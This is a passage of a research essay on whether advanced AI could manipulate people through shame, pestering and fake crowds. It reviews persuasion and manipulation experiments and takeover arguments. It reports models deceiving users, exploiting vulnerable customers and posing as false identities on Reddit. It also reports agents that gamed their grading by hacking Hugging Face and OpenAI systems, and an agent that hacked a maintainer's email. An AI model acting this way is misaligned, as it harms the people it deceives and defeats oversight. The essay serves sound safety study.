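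However, the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade with information, because earlier work had found that this changed opinions best. The experiment therefore shows what made this AI persuasive, but not how persuasive other methods could be. A system that was free to choose its methods, or that had practised using guilt and awkwardness for years, might have kept some advantage in short messages.

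### Information is not always a reason

The participants in these conversations were bad at judging the claims they heard, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AI systems persuade people rationally. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had lied.

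Suppose a chatbot gives a man thirty facts about rail nationalisation in ten minutes, and eight are wrong. He can't check them all that quickly, so he may decide that a position with so many facts behind it must be sound. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this possible, but their data fit two other explanations equally well. Each fact may persuade him a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to him. If he is judging the position by the sheer number of facts, the AI is exploiting a mental shortcut. That would fail Claudia Mills's test for rational persuasion, because worse reasons would have worked just as well.

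People may also resist persuasion less when it comes from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They seem to have thought that an AI's position was fixed, so there was no point in trying to change it.

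This complicates the earlier finding that people feel less social pressure from machines. Someone who isn't worried about offending a chatbot may also not bother to argue with it, and so hear its case without forming objections. The questions were trivial, though, and people would presumably argue harder about something they cared about.

### Moving people to act

In the fourth of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Those who talked to the canvassers gave about 7p more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than that same comparison group.

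Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that gifts of less than a pound may be poor evidence of how people make real donations. The participants were also giving away part of a bonus that the study had just offered them, which doesn't show that they would set up monthly payments from their own accounts.

The text format probably hurt the canvassers more than the AI, because it took away the advantages of asking in person, including the awkwardness of refusing. So the result doesn't show that the AI would beat a canvasser at the door. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that video has added little to the effect of political messages in recent studies, but someone watching a video doesn't have to turn anyone away.

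It is less clear what made people give. The researchers had told the AI to inform people about what a donation would achieve. But participants also rated it higher than the canvassers on every other tactic the researchers asked about, including getting people to make small commitments that lead to larger ones. People who have just been generous may rate whoever persuaded them highly on everything, so these ratings are weak evidence of what the AI did.

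Another set of experiments gives more reason to doubt that information drives action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin et al., 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 participants. Conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Information explained the changes in opinion, as before, but the researchers found no evidence that it explained the changes in behaviour.

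This means the four levers could have had an effect, since people often act for reasons that have little to do with what they believe. But it doesn't show that embarrassment or pressure was the reason they acted. A person might sign a petition because the chatbot asked directly, or because signing took only a few seconds.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, in most cases about ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment received a new bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Fading is a serious problem for a political party campaigning months before an election, but it hardly matters when the persuader needs someone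 to act the same day, for example by opening a door.

### When researchers add manipulative tactics

Two sets of experiments come closer to the levers by telling a model to manipulate people. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed it with one of three chatbots: a neutral one that tried to help, one with a hidden aim of steering them to a harmful option, or one with the same aim and a set of established psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option:

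| Chatbot | Purchases | Emotional problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, with 35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim.)

The hidden aim made a large difference, and adding the tactics did not increase it. The most likely reason is that people already trusted the chatbot. At least three-quarters of those who talked to a manipulative chatbot described it as helpful, and people who trust an adviser will often take bad advice without further pressure. The tactics may even have made the hidden aim easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people who faced the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those who faced the hidden aim alone.

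The experiment had only about forty people for each chatbot and type of decision, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from the tactics. It also provides little evidence about guilt, because the model, given a choice of tactics, mostly relied on pleasing people. It used guilt in only 2.4% of its replies about purchases and 5.1% of those about emotional problems.

The Google DeepMind study is much larger and has similar results. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. In conversations about public policy, the model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when its instructions called for them, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. The study detected no difference between the two conditions in how many people in these conversations changed their beliefs, signed a petition or donated. But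 the instructions to manipulate did strengthen more people's existing views about an investment and reverse more people's preferences between two food supplements.

Conversations with appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to succeed than those without. This could mean that guilt and fear put people off, as reactance would predict. But a model may also turn to guilt when persuasion is already failing, in which case the tactic would be associated with failure without causing it. Conversations in which the model maligned other people, or made the participant doubt their surroundings, were more likely to succeed. The researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so some of these links may be due to chance.

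Results also differed considerably between topics and countries. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health. In health conversations where it was not instructed to manipulate, it strengthened fewer people's views than a set of printed reviews did. Its safety training may have made its health conversations dull, and participants did rate it as more repetitive in them.

### The covert Reddit experiment

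Researchers in Zurich ran the closest thing to a field test on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The researchers posted AI-written replies from several anonymous accounts without telling the forum's users. According to Linch, the accounts were better at changing minds than about 98% of the human users. In an OpenAI test where paid raters judged arguments written for similar posts, the same model, GPT-4o, scored at about the 78th percentile.

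The AI lied about who it was, posing as a rape victim, a counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Lies like these exploit a social weakness directly, since people find it hard to tell someone who says he has been through something terrible that he is wrong about it. Linch thinks the lying makes the experiment more realistic than the laboratory ones, because anyone who uses AI to do serious harm will also cheat.

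The r/ChangeMyView experiment is still weak evidence about what worked. The accounts combined false identities with fluent arguments, and the overall result doesn't show how much each contributed. The two percentiles also measure different things, since one reflects the reactions of the forum's users and the other the opinions of paid raters. People who post on r/ChangeMyView are unusual in that they have asked strangers to change their minds. The researchers also abandoned the study after a public backlash, so there will probably be no careful account of it.

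### From the laboratory to the world

Until recently, it wasn't clear that AI persuaded better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference. The average gap was 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's responses vary). But its search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7. More than half of the comparisons also used a single written message, although AI seems to persuade best in conversation.

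In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reads these studies as part of a clear trend in which AI caught up with ordinary people and then overtook experts. Tadepalli adds that most of the variation in the meta-analysis came from the model, the topic and the type of exchange. Hölbling and colleagues are more cautious about that. They used five factors to explain only twelve results, which can produce a good fit by chance. The same analysis found GPT-3 models more persuasive than the GPT-4 models that replaced them, which is hard to believe.

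Tadepalli's main argument is that if every campaign and intelligence agency can now get superhuman persuasion, there should be signs of it outside the laboratory. Tadepalli finds none. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar view and puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in the broad sense. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments.

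The strongest evidence on the other side comes from experiments during real election campaigns, published in *Nature* in 2025. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that a conversation with a chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to ten points. About one in ten people there, and about one in 25 in the US, changed how they said they would vote. Here too, the chatbots mostly relied on politeness and evidence, and they were much less persuasive when told not to use facts.

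The elections and voters were real, but the researchers had recruited the voters online and assigned them a conversation about politics. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, pointed out that intending to vote is not the same as voting. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI costs $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This cost advantage is useful to a campaign but far from overwhelming.

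*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) compared covert and open persuasion by chatbots in a study of 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

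The two groups heard very different amounts of persuasion, so the result doesn't by itself show that open argument works better than covert influence. The covert chatbot had to wait for economic policy to come up, and most people don't often discuss that with a chatbot. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

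That conclusion seems right for mass politics. A lack of visible effects is weaker evidence about covert influence in general, since anyone who persuaded people secretly would have no reason to announce it. Some of the levers also get attention more easily than arguments do, such as repeated approval requests on a phone or a contractor standing at the front desk. A system that targets one engineer who already uses it every day doesn't have to compete with everything else on the internet. It would still have to get him to do something he has good reason not to do, and political experiments don't measure how hard that is.

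### Opinions, donations and harmful compliance

In the phone-search experiment, 100 of 103 students agreed after hearing only a vague reason. The best AI persuaders moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. We can't rank these results, because the first counts people who complied and the second measures how far opinions shifted. But the phone-search experiment does show that a request can get nearly everyone to comply without an argument, so a manipulator who wants someone's password doesn't need to change what that person believes about passwords.

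How much an action demands of people also affects how much difference persuasion makes. Suppose people's willingness to act follows a bell curve, they act when it passes some threshold, and a conversation raises everyone's willingness by half a standard deviation. If half of them would have signed a petition anyway, about 69% now sign, a rise of 19 points. But if only about one person in 740 would have leaked a company secret, the same conversation raises that to about one in 160, a rise of about half a point. The numbers are invented, but they show why a large effect on petitions need not mean a large effect on leaks.

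No experiment has measured how far an AI could raise the real rate of such leaks, and one is unlikely, because no ethics committee would let researchers blackmail a random half of their participants over a real affair or wear them down with calls every night for a month. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm to participants would be indefensible, so they used invented charities, funds and food supplements, and told people the truth afterwards. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary decisions and excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress, although a manipulator might choose those people.

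These rules probably make the levers look weaker than they are, because the experiments leave out the harshest tactics and the most vulnerable people. The rules could also make the levers look stronger, since participants who know they are in a study may go along with things they would refuse at work. Most of the evidence on threats and prolonged pestering will probably still come from crimes and accidents, where nobody records how many people refused.

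## What greater intelligence would add

Crimes and accidents show what fraudsters and present-day software can do with embarrassment, irritation and crowds. Claim 3 is that a much more intelligent system would do far better. Nobody can test this directly, but researchers have studied some of the skills it would need, such as predicting people's reactions and identifying who gives in easily.

A manipulator uses these skills in a loop, forming a picture of a person, choosing what to do, watching the response and correcting the picture. For example, if a customer goes quiet at the mention of monthly payments, a good salesman switches to the free servicing. A program can run the same loop on thousands of customers at once and use what it learns from one to help it with the next.

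An accurate picture is worth most when mistakes are expensive. Suppose an employee would give in to exactly one of three approaches: a hurt appeal, a stream of reminders, or a message saying that all his colleagues have agreed. The manipulator doesn't know which, so it tries them in random order. After each failure there is a chance *d* that the employee reports it, which ends the attempt. The chance of success is

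(1 + (1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)²) / 3

which is 95% if *d* is 5%, but only 58% if *d* is 50%. A manipulator that knew the right approach in advance would succeed every time. Better prediction therefore adds 5 points when failure is cheap and 42 when the employee is quite likely to report it. If none of the approaches would work on him, the most that an accurate picture can do is tell the manipulator to leave him alone.

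### A network trained to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built this loop from two neural networks. They trained the first on records of people playing a simple game, so that it imitated people by predicting a player's next move from earlier moves and their results. They then trained the second, the adversary, to steer the first, rewarding the adversary whenever the first network did what they wanted. They used an imitation because training the adversary on people would have taken too many games and too much waiting. Finally, they tested the adversary on people recruited online.

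In the first game, players chose between a left and a right square 100 times and earned a cent each time their chosen square paid out. The adversary decided before each turn which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people favour one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it couldn't just give that square more. The 157 people who played against it chose that square 70% of the time, when one would expect about 50%.

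Simulated games show how it did this. The adversary rewarded the target square early on, then assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player hardly ever saw them. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once and go straight back. The adversary put a reward on that square just after they left it.

The second game tested self-control. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common shape but not for the rare one, which appeared a tenth of the time. The adversary could only choose the order of the shapes. The 139 people who faced its order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This adversary received no information about how each person was responding, so it relied on general tendencies, such as people making more mistakes on the rare shape later in the task.

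The third game involved trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money, worth a cent each, and could invest any of it with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much to pay back. They trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make both sides' earnings equal. proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You*, a magazine article about the research, gives approximate totals, from which we can work out what the people earned:

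| How the adversary repaid | Adversary earned | Person earned | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To maximise its own earnings | 270 | 145 | 415 |
| To equalise earnings | 230 | 240 | 470 |
| At random | 190 | 260 | 450 |

People who faced the selfish adversary ended up, on average, about 55 units below the 200 they would have kept by never investing. The adversary repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing more, and returned nothing in the last round. Human swindlers have long used this method, but the network learned it without being taught.

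These games are far simpler than a conversation. The adversary had at most five options per turn, the stakes were a few dollars at most, and none of the games involved embarrassment, irritation or a crowd. The results also depended on having the right model of the target. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary that steered a standard learning algorithm successfully 73% of the time. The same adversary succeeded only 58% of the time against the network that imitated people, barely better than chance. A superintelligence that was slightly wrong about how people work might also lose much of its advantage.

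Dezfouli and colleagues point out that their imitation network learned from people in ordinary games, so its predictions may be poor in the unusual situations that an adversary creates. This is a bigger problem for predicting how people respond to embarrassment, irritation and social pressure than for predicting how they play games, because companies have enormous records of people choosing products and answering emails, but few of people deciding whether to give in to a threat. A superintelligence could perhaps work out how people would react from a general understanding of them, as a good novelist does, but we don't know how accurate it would be.

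Some manipulation needs hardly any understanding. proto.life also describes a word game called Adversarial Taboo, in which one player tries to get the other to say a secret word. The attacking program repeated Reddit comments that had prompted other users to say the word. It won 46% of its games against people, lost 10% and tied the rest. This suggests that much simpler programs can already do part of what a superintelligence could.

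### Learning whom to target

A manipulator can also improve its results by choosing its targets. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that language models can learn to do this without being told to manipulate. They repeatedly retrained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get better ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the users asked a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling or drinking. Some rated it highly for encouraging them to carry on, while the others preferred sound advice.

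Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. It told one simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling her pharmacy's medication was a clever plan. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% of such users scored no worse than before training.

The susceptible users in this experiment were easy to find because their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, so the researchers tried less obvious clues. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to treat people who liked red as susceptible. In another, all users had the same profile and opening message, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully towards 75% of the susceptible users and 20% of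 the others.

These rates may look good partly because half of the users in this version were susceptible. If only 2% had been, a system with the same rates would correctly target 1.5 of every hundred users and mistakenly target 19.6, or about thirteen mistakes for each success. A manipulator that read people this badly would soon attract complaints. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the share of susceptible users, so a system might become more careful when such users were rare, but it would probably also miss more of them.

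The training rewarded the model for pleasing people, and pestering and shaming usually annoy them, so the experiment provides limited evidence about embarrassment, irritation and social pressure. A company that trained a chatbot on users' ratings would probably train most of the pestering out of it. But a company that rewarded it for minutes of use or for sales could end up with more pestering, since De Freitas and colleagues found that guilt and pressure made people stay a little longer.

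Later research supports the general worry. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. These are relative increases that don't show how common deception became, so the largest one could come from a small starting figure.

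*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real users' ratings of their conversations with Claude. People gave above-average ratings to conversations that could disempower them, for example by distorting their view of reality. But when a conversation seemed to have actually distorted a user's values or actions, ratings were well below average. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated better answers. Still, they suggest that people can reward the early stages of manipulation more than its results.

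Businesses can also give a model a reason to exploit people. For *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as customer assistants for invented companies. They recorded which of two options each model recommended by itself, then told it to get the customer to take the other one. For example, an airline customer might choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. When the customer mentioned that money was very tight, one model gave that as a reason to take the voucher.

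Fourteen of the models followed such instructions, and twelve used a customer's distress or lack of money to do so. Across the nine open models, customers who said money was tight faced this kind of exploitation more often than those who said it was no problem, and the instruction widened the gap by 10.4 percentage points. For anxious customers, the figure was 6.7 points. But the models didn't exploit every weakness they found. It made no difference whether customers had anyone to talk the decision over with, and the models exploited customers who admitted ignorance less than those who claimed knowledge.

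Newer models were not consistently worse. The newest Gemini model in the experiment showed some of the largest effects, while GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's choice in at most 2.1% of its replies. This suggests that a developer's training affects how much a model exploits people, and that ability alone does not determine it.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity to manipulate from its efficacy, meaning how well the manipulation works. Jiang and colleagues measured only propensity. They counted what the assistants wrote, and no real customer had to decide whether to take the voucher.

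### What a personal profile adds

Personalisation, which means fitting a message to what is known about its recipient, is a different skill from choosing the right person. People often cite a figure of 64% as evidence that AI is very good at personalisation.

The figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

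GPT-4 with the profile raised the odds of a higher agreement score by 81.2%, compared with a human who had no profile. We can turn a ratio of odds *θ* into a share of contests won with the formula

*θ* / (1 + *θ*)

which for 1.812 gives 64.4%. So if we compare personalised GPT-4 with a human and ignore ties, GPT-4 is the more persuasive one about 64% of the time. The figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64% of people. In a simpler analysis, its advantage over a human came to 0.36 points on the five-point scale. On the topics about which people felt most strongly, it had no statistically significant advantage.

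The figure also mixes the effect of the profile with the effect of being a machine, since it compares a machine that had a profile with a human who didn't. Isolating the profile's effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. Salvi and colleagues first reported a significant difference there too, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that result in September 2026 after finding a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). On the corrected figures, GPT-4 with the profile would beat GPT-4 without it in about 60% of contests, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%, so the profile may have helped a good deal or not at all.

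Other results are mixed. Tailoring messages to individuals barely helped in the large political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) likewise describes large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong general prompt. In their review, Hölbling and colleagues found only one study that had explicitly tested personalisation by language models, so until recently there was little evidence either way.

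*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals raised more money for charity than general ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals personalised for the wrong person did worse than general ones. A reader who sees that a message is meant for somebody else may decide it has nothing to do with her. A manipulator who misjudges a target can therefore do worse than one who uses a general appeal.

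The profiles in these experiments contained a few demographic facts. A year of someone's email would give an assistant far more information, possibly including that the person is behind on a project or avoids a particular colleague. Nobody has tested how much this kind of information adds.

Personalisation would probably help much more with some kinds of pressure than with others. A threat of exposure needs a particular secret, unless the blackmailer is bluffing. A fake crowd is more convincing if it includes the names of real colleagues. Someone trying to wear down an accounts clerk would benefit from knowing which Friday she runs the payroll. But the experimenter in the phone-search study used no profile and still got nearly everyone to comply, so personalisation could have added almost nothing there.

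### The limits of prediction

Knowing a lot about a person doesn't necessarily allow anyone to predict what they will do. In 2020, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams used data from a long-running study of families to predict six life outcomes, including layoffs and evictions. Some teams relied on theory and others on machine learning with many variables, but even the best predictions were not very accurate.

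One reason to be careful with such results is that a program can predict a rare event badly and still seem accurate. Only 6% of families in the training data had been through an eviction, so a program that predicted no evictions would be right about 94% of the time and identify none of the families at risk. Similarly, high overall accuracy may not help a manipulator find the one employee in a hundred who would leak a password.

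For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 families to find out why predictions of life outcomes are "surprisingly inaccurate" despite advances in AI. They think the sources of unpredictability they found may apply widely. If an eviction depends on something that happens after the data end, such as an illness or a quarrel with a landlord, a more intelligent system won't find it in the data.

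Newer models can nevertheless get more information from the same material. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models predicted the cognitive ability and education of people born in Britain in 1958 from essays they had written. The predictions were about as good as those from genetic data or expert assessments, or better. According to the paper's limitations section, results from this generation may not apply to today's pupils. Lasting traits can evidently be inferred from a person's writing, but education and cognitive ability are much more stable than someone's willingness to do a favour at a given moment.

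A manipulator has an easier task than the teams in the Challenge, because it needs to guess what someone will do in the next minute rather than where they will be living in six years. It can also arrange the person's circumstances during that minute to suit itself. Dezfouli's adversary did well by predicting one move at a time and correcting itself. Nagging works similarly, since the manipulator learns something from each refusal and can usually ask again.

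This advantage disappears when there is only one chance. Once a blackmailer has sent a threat, the target knows what it is, and if it fails, the blackmailer learns from the mistake too late. Prediction therefore matters most for threats of exposure, which are also the hardest to practice. Crowd pressure falls in between, because a system could test the mood of a discussion with one harmless comment before bringing in the other accounts.

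### Whether human skill is close to the ceiling

Claim 3 also depends on how far a superintelligence could exceed human skill at influencing people. The contests with elite debaters and the diminishing gains from larger models concern political arguments, and a superintelligence could be different in kind from current models. The dispute therefore rests mostly on general arguments, which are stronger for some means of influence than for others.

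A low success rate today doesn't show how much a superintelligence could improve on it, because it can mean either that a better method exists or that no method would work. Judged by refusals alone, face-to-face awkwardness leaves almost no room for improvement, since nearly every student gave up a phone. Asch's groups leave more, since they failed more often than they succeeded. Emailed questionnaires seem to leave the most, since almost nobody filled them in, but a superintelligence couldn't embarrass people with an email that they never opened.

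#### Combining every persuader's skill

One argument that a superintelligence could be much more persuasive than humans is that people differ in whom they listen to. A man may ignore his doctor and listen to his brother, while his neighbour does the reverse. A system that had every persuader's skill, and knew which to use on whom, should therefore do better than any single human.

How much better depends on whether the same people are easy for everyone. Suppose ten persuaders can each sway 30% of a population. If their successes are independent of one another, then the share of people whom at least one of them can sway is

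1 − 0.7¹⁰

or about 97%. If the same 30% give in to all ten, it is still 30%. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and the system would still have to work out which persuader suits which person.

Another problem with the argument is that influence often depends on who is asking, and not only on skills that can be copied. A mother can make her son feel awkward about missing her birthday because she is his mother. He would feel no duty to software that copied her phrasing perfectly, unless it pretended to be her. Combining skills would therefore help a system less with making people feel awkward than with blackmail, since a blackmailer needs no relationship with the victim. It would also help little with pestering, which doesn't require charm, though a system could learn when each person is most tired.

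Greater intelligence should help most with conformity. One system could surround an engineer with other engineers and a new parent with other parents, whereas a human persuader belongs to only a few groups. But five AI agents did not influence people more than three did, so a better-chosen crowd might still face the same limit.

#### A modest advantage may be enough

Another argument is that a superintelligence wouldn't need overwhelming skill if it could approach many people. Suppose a human manipulator gets one person in a hundred to leak a password, and a slightly better system gets two. If each approaches a hundred people, the human has a 63% chance of at least one success and the system an 87% chance.

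The same multiplication applies to the risk of being caught. To use invented numbers, if 5% of those who refuse report the attempt, it is more than 99% likely that somebody will report it. If shame keeps all but 0.5% quiet, the chance falls to about 39%. A modest advantage is therefore most useful with embarrassing secrets, because victims often tell no one. It is less useful for pestering, because people readily complain about what annoys them. A false crowd can be exposed as soon as two targets compare notes, so a system that used one on many people would need different accounts each time.

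People also adapt. Once a fraud becomes common, companies warn their staff about it and software makers change their products, as Microsoft did with its remote-help program. A more intelligent system could invent new versions, but its targets would already be suspicious of the old ones. A modest advantage would be more useful to a system that used it once than to one that relied on it for years.

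#### The limits of words

Some people doubt that any intelligence could do much with words alone, just as a brilliant doctor can't set a broken leg over the telephone. But the doctor can tell someone in the room how to do it, and a superintelligence could likewise act through another person if it could persuade or pay one to help.

In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in text conversations and reported that some of the people playing its guards agreed to let it out. He never published the conversations, and the guards knew they were playing a game with a human, so this is weak evidence about what a real AI could do.

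The objection is strongest for awkwardness, which loses most of its force when nobody is physically present. It is much weaker for exposure, because a threat to reveal a real secret takes only a sentence. Pestering requires only a way to reach the target, and it ends when the target blocks the sender. Clever wording would not make up for lacking the secret or the access. Conformity seems to survive in text to some degree, since people changed their answers when several chatbots disagreed with them.

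#### Evolution and resistance

A further objection is that natural selection may have already made people good at both persuading and resisting persuasion. People have tried to influence one another for as long as they have lived in groups, and those who were too easy to exploit presumably did badly. This would leave less room to improve on human skill in persuasion than in mathematics, which our ancestors had little need for.

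This is plausible, but the defences may depend on conditions that software changes. In a small group, someone who constantly used embarrassment to get his way would soon have a bad reputation, but a system can abandon an account and open another. It can also pester people without anyone having to spend time doing it, and it can pose as five different people who all disagree with someone, which it couldn't do face to face.

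Natural selection also didn't remove these weaknesses. People still find it hard to refuse someone to his face, perhaps because the benefit of staying on good terms with the group usually outweighed the harm from an occasional bad bargain. If so, the weakness comes with a benefit, and people can't easily train themselves out of it. Nobody has measured how much this tendency helped or harmed our ancestors, so the argument from evolution should count for little in either direction.

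#### Einstein's cat

In a 2016 talk against fears of superintelligence, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued that an AI could be far more intelligent than people and still be unable to get them to do things. He compared it to Einstein trying to get his unwilling cat into a carrier. Einstein's intelligence would not help him much, so he would have to use force, and even that might well fail.

The example shows that greater intelligence does not automatically bring control. But people of ordinary intelligence do get cats into carriers, often by leaving food inside for a few days and closing the door at the right moment. They succeed because they know a few ways in which cats are predictable, and the argument about levers depends on people being predictable in some ways too. They also need food and a door, so the example fits the objection about words better than a general claim that intelligence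 is useless.

A cat is also a poor stand-in for a person when it comes to embarrassment and conformity. Einstein could not have got a cat into a carrier by threatening to embarrass it or by pointing out that other cats had gone into theirs. Irritation might have worked, since a cat will leave a room to get away from a noise. People are open to more kinds of manipulation, but they can also ask a colleague whether a request makes sense.

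## Whether a superintelligence would choose these levers

A system that could easily shame or pester people into helping it might still have no reason to do so. For claim 4 to hold, the system must want something that people might prevent it from getting. Embarrassment, irritation or social pressure must also be a better way to deal with those people than alternatives such as paying them.

### Why influence over people would be useful

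Most aims are easier to achieve with some control over the people who could help or interfere. An AI that wants to run a factory, or just get a high mark in a test, does better if nobody switches it off halfway, so it could have a reason to control people without disliking them.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, made a version of this argument in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would make the decisions that matter and a person who tried to stop them would have as little effect as one trying to stop the US military. He thinks that current training produces models that want high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

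Christiano's main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing agents on computer security. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) gives his account. The agents found that cheating was the fastest way to finish, and they hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, to learn how OpenAI was grading them. Within a week they controlled parts of OpenAI's own systems and were giving themselves high marks. Christiano says the agents still lacked both a view of humans as obstacles to overcome and an ambition to take over completely.

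He fears that a similar failure in 2028 could include both. He says such systems would prefer people to be distracted, and whatever people rely on to be hacked or manipulated. Irritation might distract people better than it makes them comply. An engineer who gets four hundred false alarms a day will probably stop reading them, and the system that sends them doesn't need her to agree to anything.

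In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano says an AI could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, an ordinary person might not know whether the AI was at fault or the government was abusing its power. Coordinated false accounts would be an obvious way to spread that doubt.

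Christiano also cites the agent that invented supporters to pressure an open-source maintainer. Field (2026) says in *'Sock puppets'* that the agent also hacked the maintainer's email. If so, it combined social pressure with a method that didn't require anyone's consent.

His estimates of the risk vary with the conditions. He compares the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if developers build AI as fast as they can, but hopes the real chance is much lower. In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He says any such number is a subjective opinion. We can infer little from these estimates about whether an AI would embarrass or pester people, because it could take over mainly by hacking, or pester people without wanting to take over.

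### Aims that are harmless, modest or better served by trade

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) lists the gaps she sees in the case for AI catastrophe. She still considers the risk a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see why anyone should think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Several of her objections apply to claim 4.

An AI's aims may not conflict much with ours. Image generators learned what faces look like without omitting features such as noses, and a system that learns human values from many examples might get them roughly right too. Grace acknowledges that this argument fails if a system only pretends to share our values during training. Christiano is more pessimistic. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting us control a superintelligence, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

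Even if Grace is right about values, a system with good values might still use embarrassment. People with ordinary values nag their children and shame their colleagues. Good values would make the system less likely to want a terrible outcome, but they wouldn't guarantee that it never nagged or shamed people.

Grace also argues that many aims are too modest or short-term to justify seizing power. Someone who wants to win the timed chess game he is playing shouldn't use that time to gather resources for better chess later. Grace would like some good romance, but taking over the universe would be an absurdly inefficient way to get it. She says it is an empirical question whether taking over would be easy enough for an AI to be worthwhile.

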